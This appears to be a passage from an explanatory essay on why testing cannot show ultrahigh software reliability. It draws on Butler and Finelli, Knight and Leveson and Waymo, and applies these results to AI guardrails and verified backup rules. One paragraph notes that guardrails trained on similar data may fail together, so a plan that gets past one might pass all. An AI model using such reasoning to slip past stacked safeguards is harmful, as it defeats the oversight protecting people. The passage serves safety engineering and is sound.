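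Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion about the limits of testing. A short Bayesian calculation shows how slowly confidence grows. Suppose an engineer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

t/(t + s).

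A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To reduce the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to one in a billion, the engineer needs about 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, the same figure as before.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend to the required failure probability, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Reaching it would take 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

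Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Different programmers can make the same mistake, so the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

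Testing can't rule out a small amount of dependence between versions. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they instead fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, but the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than the engineers believed. The same problem would arise with several AI guardrails trained on similar data, since a plan that got past one might get past them all.

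Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 16 days. A guardrail could benefit from this, because a computer can run queries from a rare class much faster than users send them. But 16 days of testing at that speed produces about 14 million answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

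### What engineers use besides testing

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

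One alternative is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish whether formal verification works better than redundant versions at these failure rates, so engineers have to choose between them by extrapolation or by reasoning about the methods. A proof also needs a precise specification, which engineers can write for many parts of a flight control system, but "serious harm" is much harder to specify for a guardrail.

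Developers can also recreate rare events in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This gives evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen, but only about kinds of crash that human drivers have already had, and only if the simulation is realistic.

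Waymo combines such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The company sets acceptance criteria for different hazards and evaluates each new version against them. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates, because they expected some uncertainty to remain even with better testing methods.

Another design pairs a complex system with a backup simple enough to verify, where either one can prevent the accident. If the backup has no flaws, the pair never fails. If it has a flaw, the worst case is that it fails whenever the main system does. The chance of an accident is therefore at most

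(chance that the main system fails) × (probability that the backup has any flaw),

provided that doubts about the two are unrelated. If the main system fails once in 10,000 cases and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is flawless, the bound is one in a million. Testing could establish the first number with about 30,000 clean checks, while the second would rest mainly on proof and inspection. For a guardrail, the backup might be a fixed rule that blocks any request to order material from a list of dangerous pathogens. Engineers could verify that rule far more easily than a neural network, but it would protect only against the pathogens on the list.
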